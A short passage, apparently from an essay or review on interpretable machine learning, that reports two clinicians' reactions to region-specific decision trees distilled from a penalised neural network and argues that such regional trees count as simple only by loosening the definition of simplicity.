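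Two clinicians found the regions helpful. An intensive-care specialist could relate the trees to familiar categories of patient, and asked for new regions that also accounted for ventilation. An HIV specialist compared two trees for one high-risk group, one drawn from the penalised network and one trained directly on that group's data. The specialist preferred the tree from the penalised network because it used more of the virus's genetic information. These are only two opinions, but the second is based on a comparison with a realistic alternative.

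Regional trees meet the objection only by loosening the definition of simple. The reader has to learn a tree for each region and know which one applies, and the method needs experts to name sensible regions in advance. With enough regions, any network would meet this definition. If each patient were a separate region, every tree would be trivial, and together the trees would only list the network's predictions.
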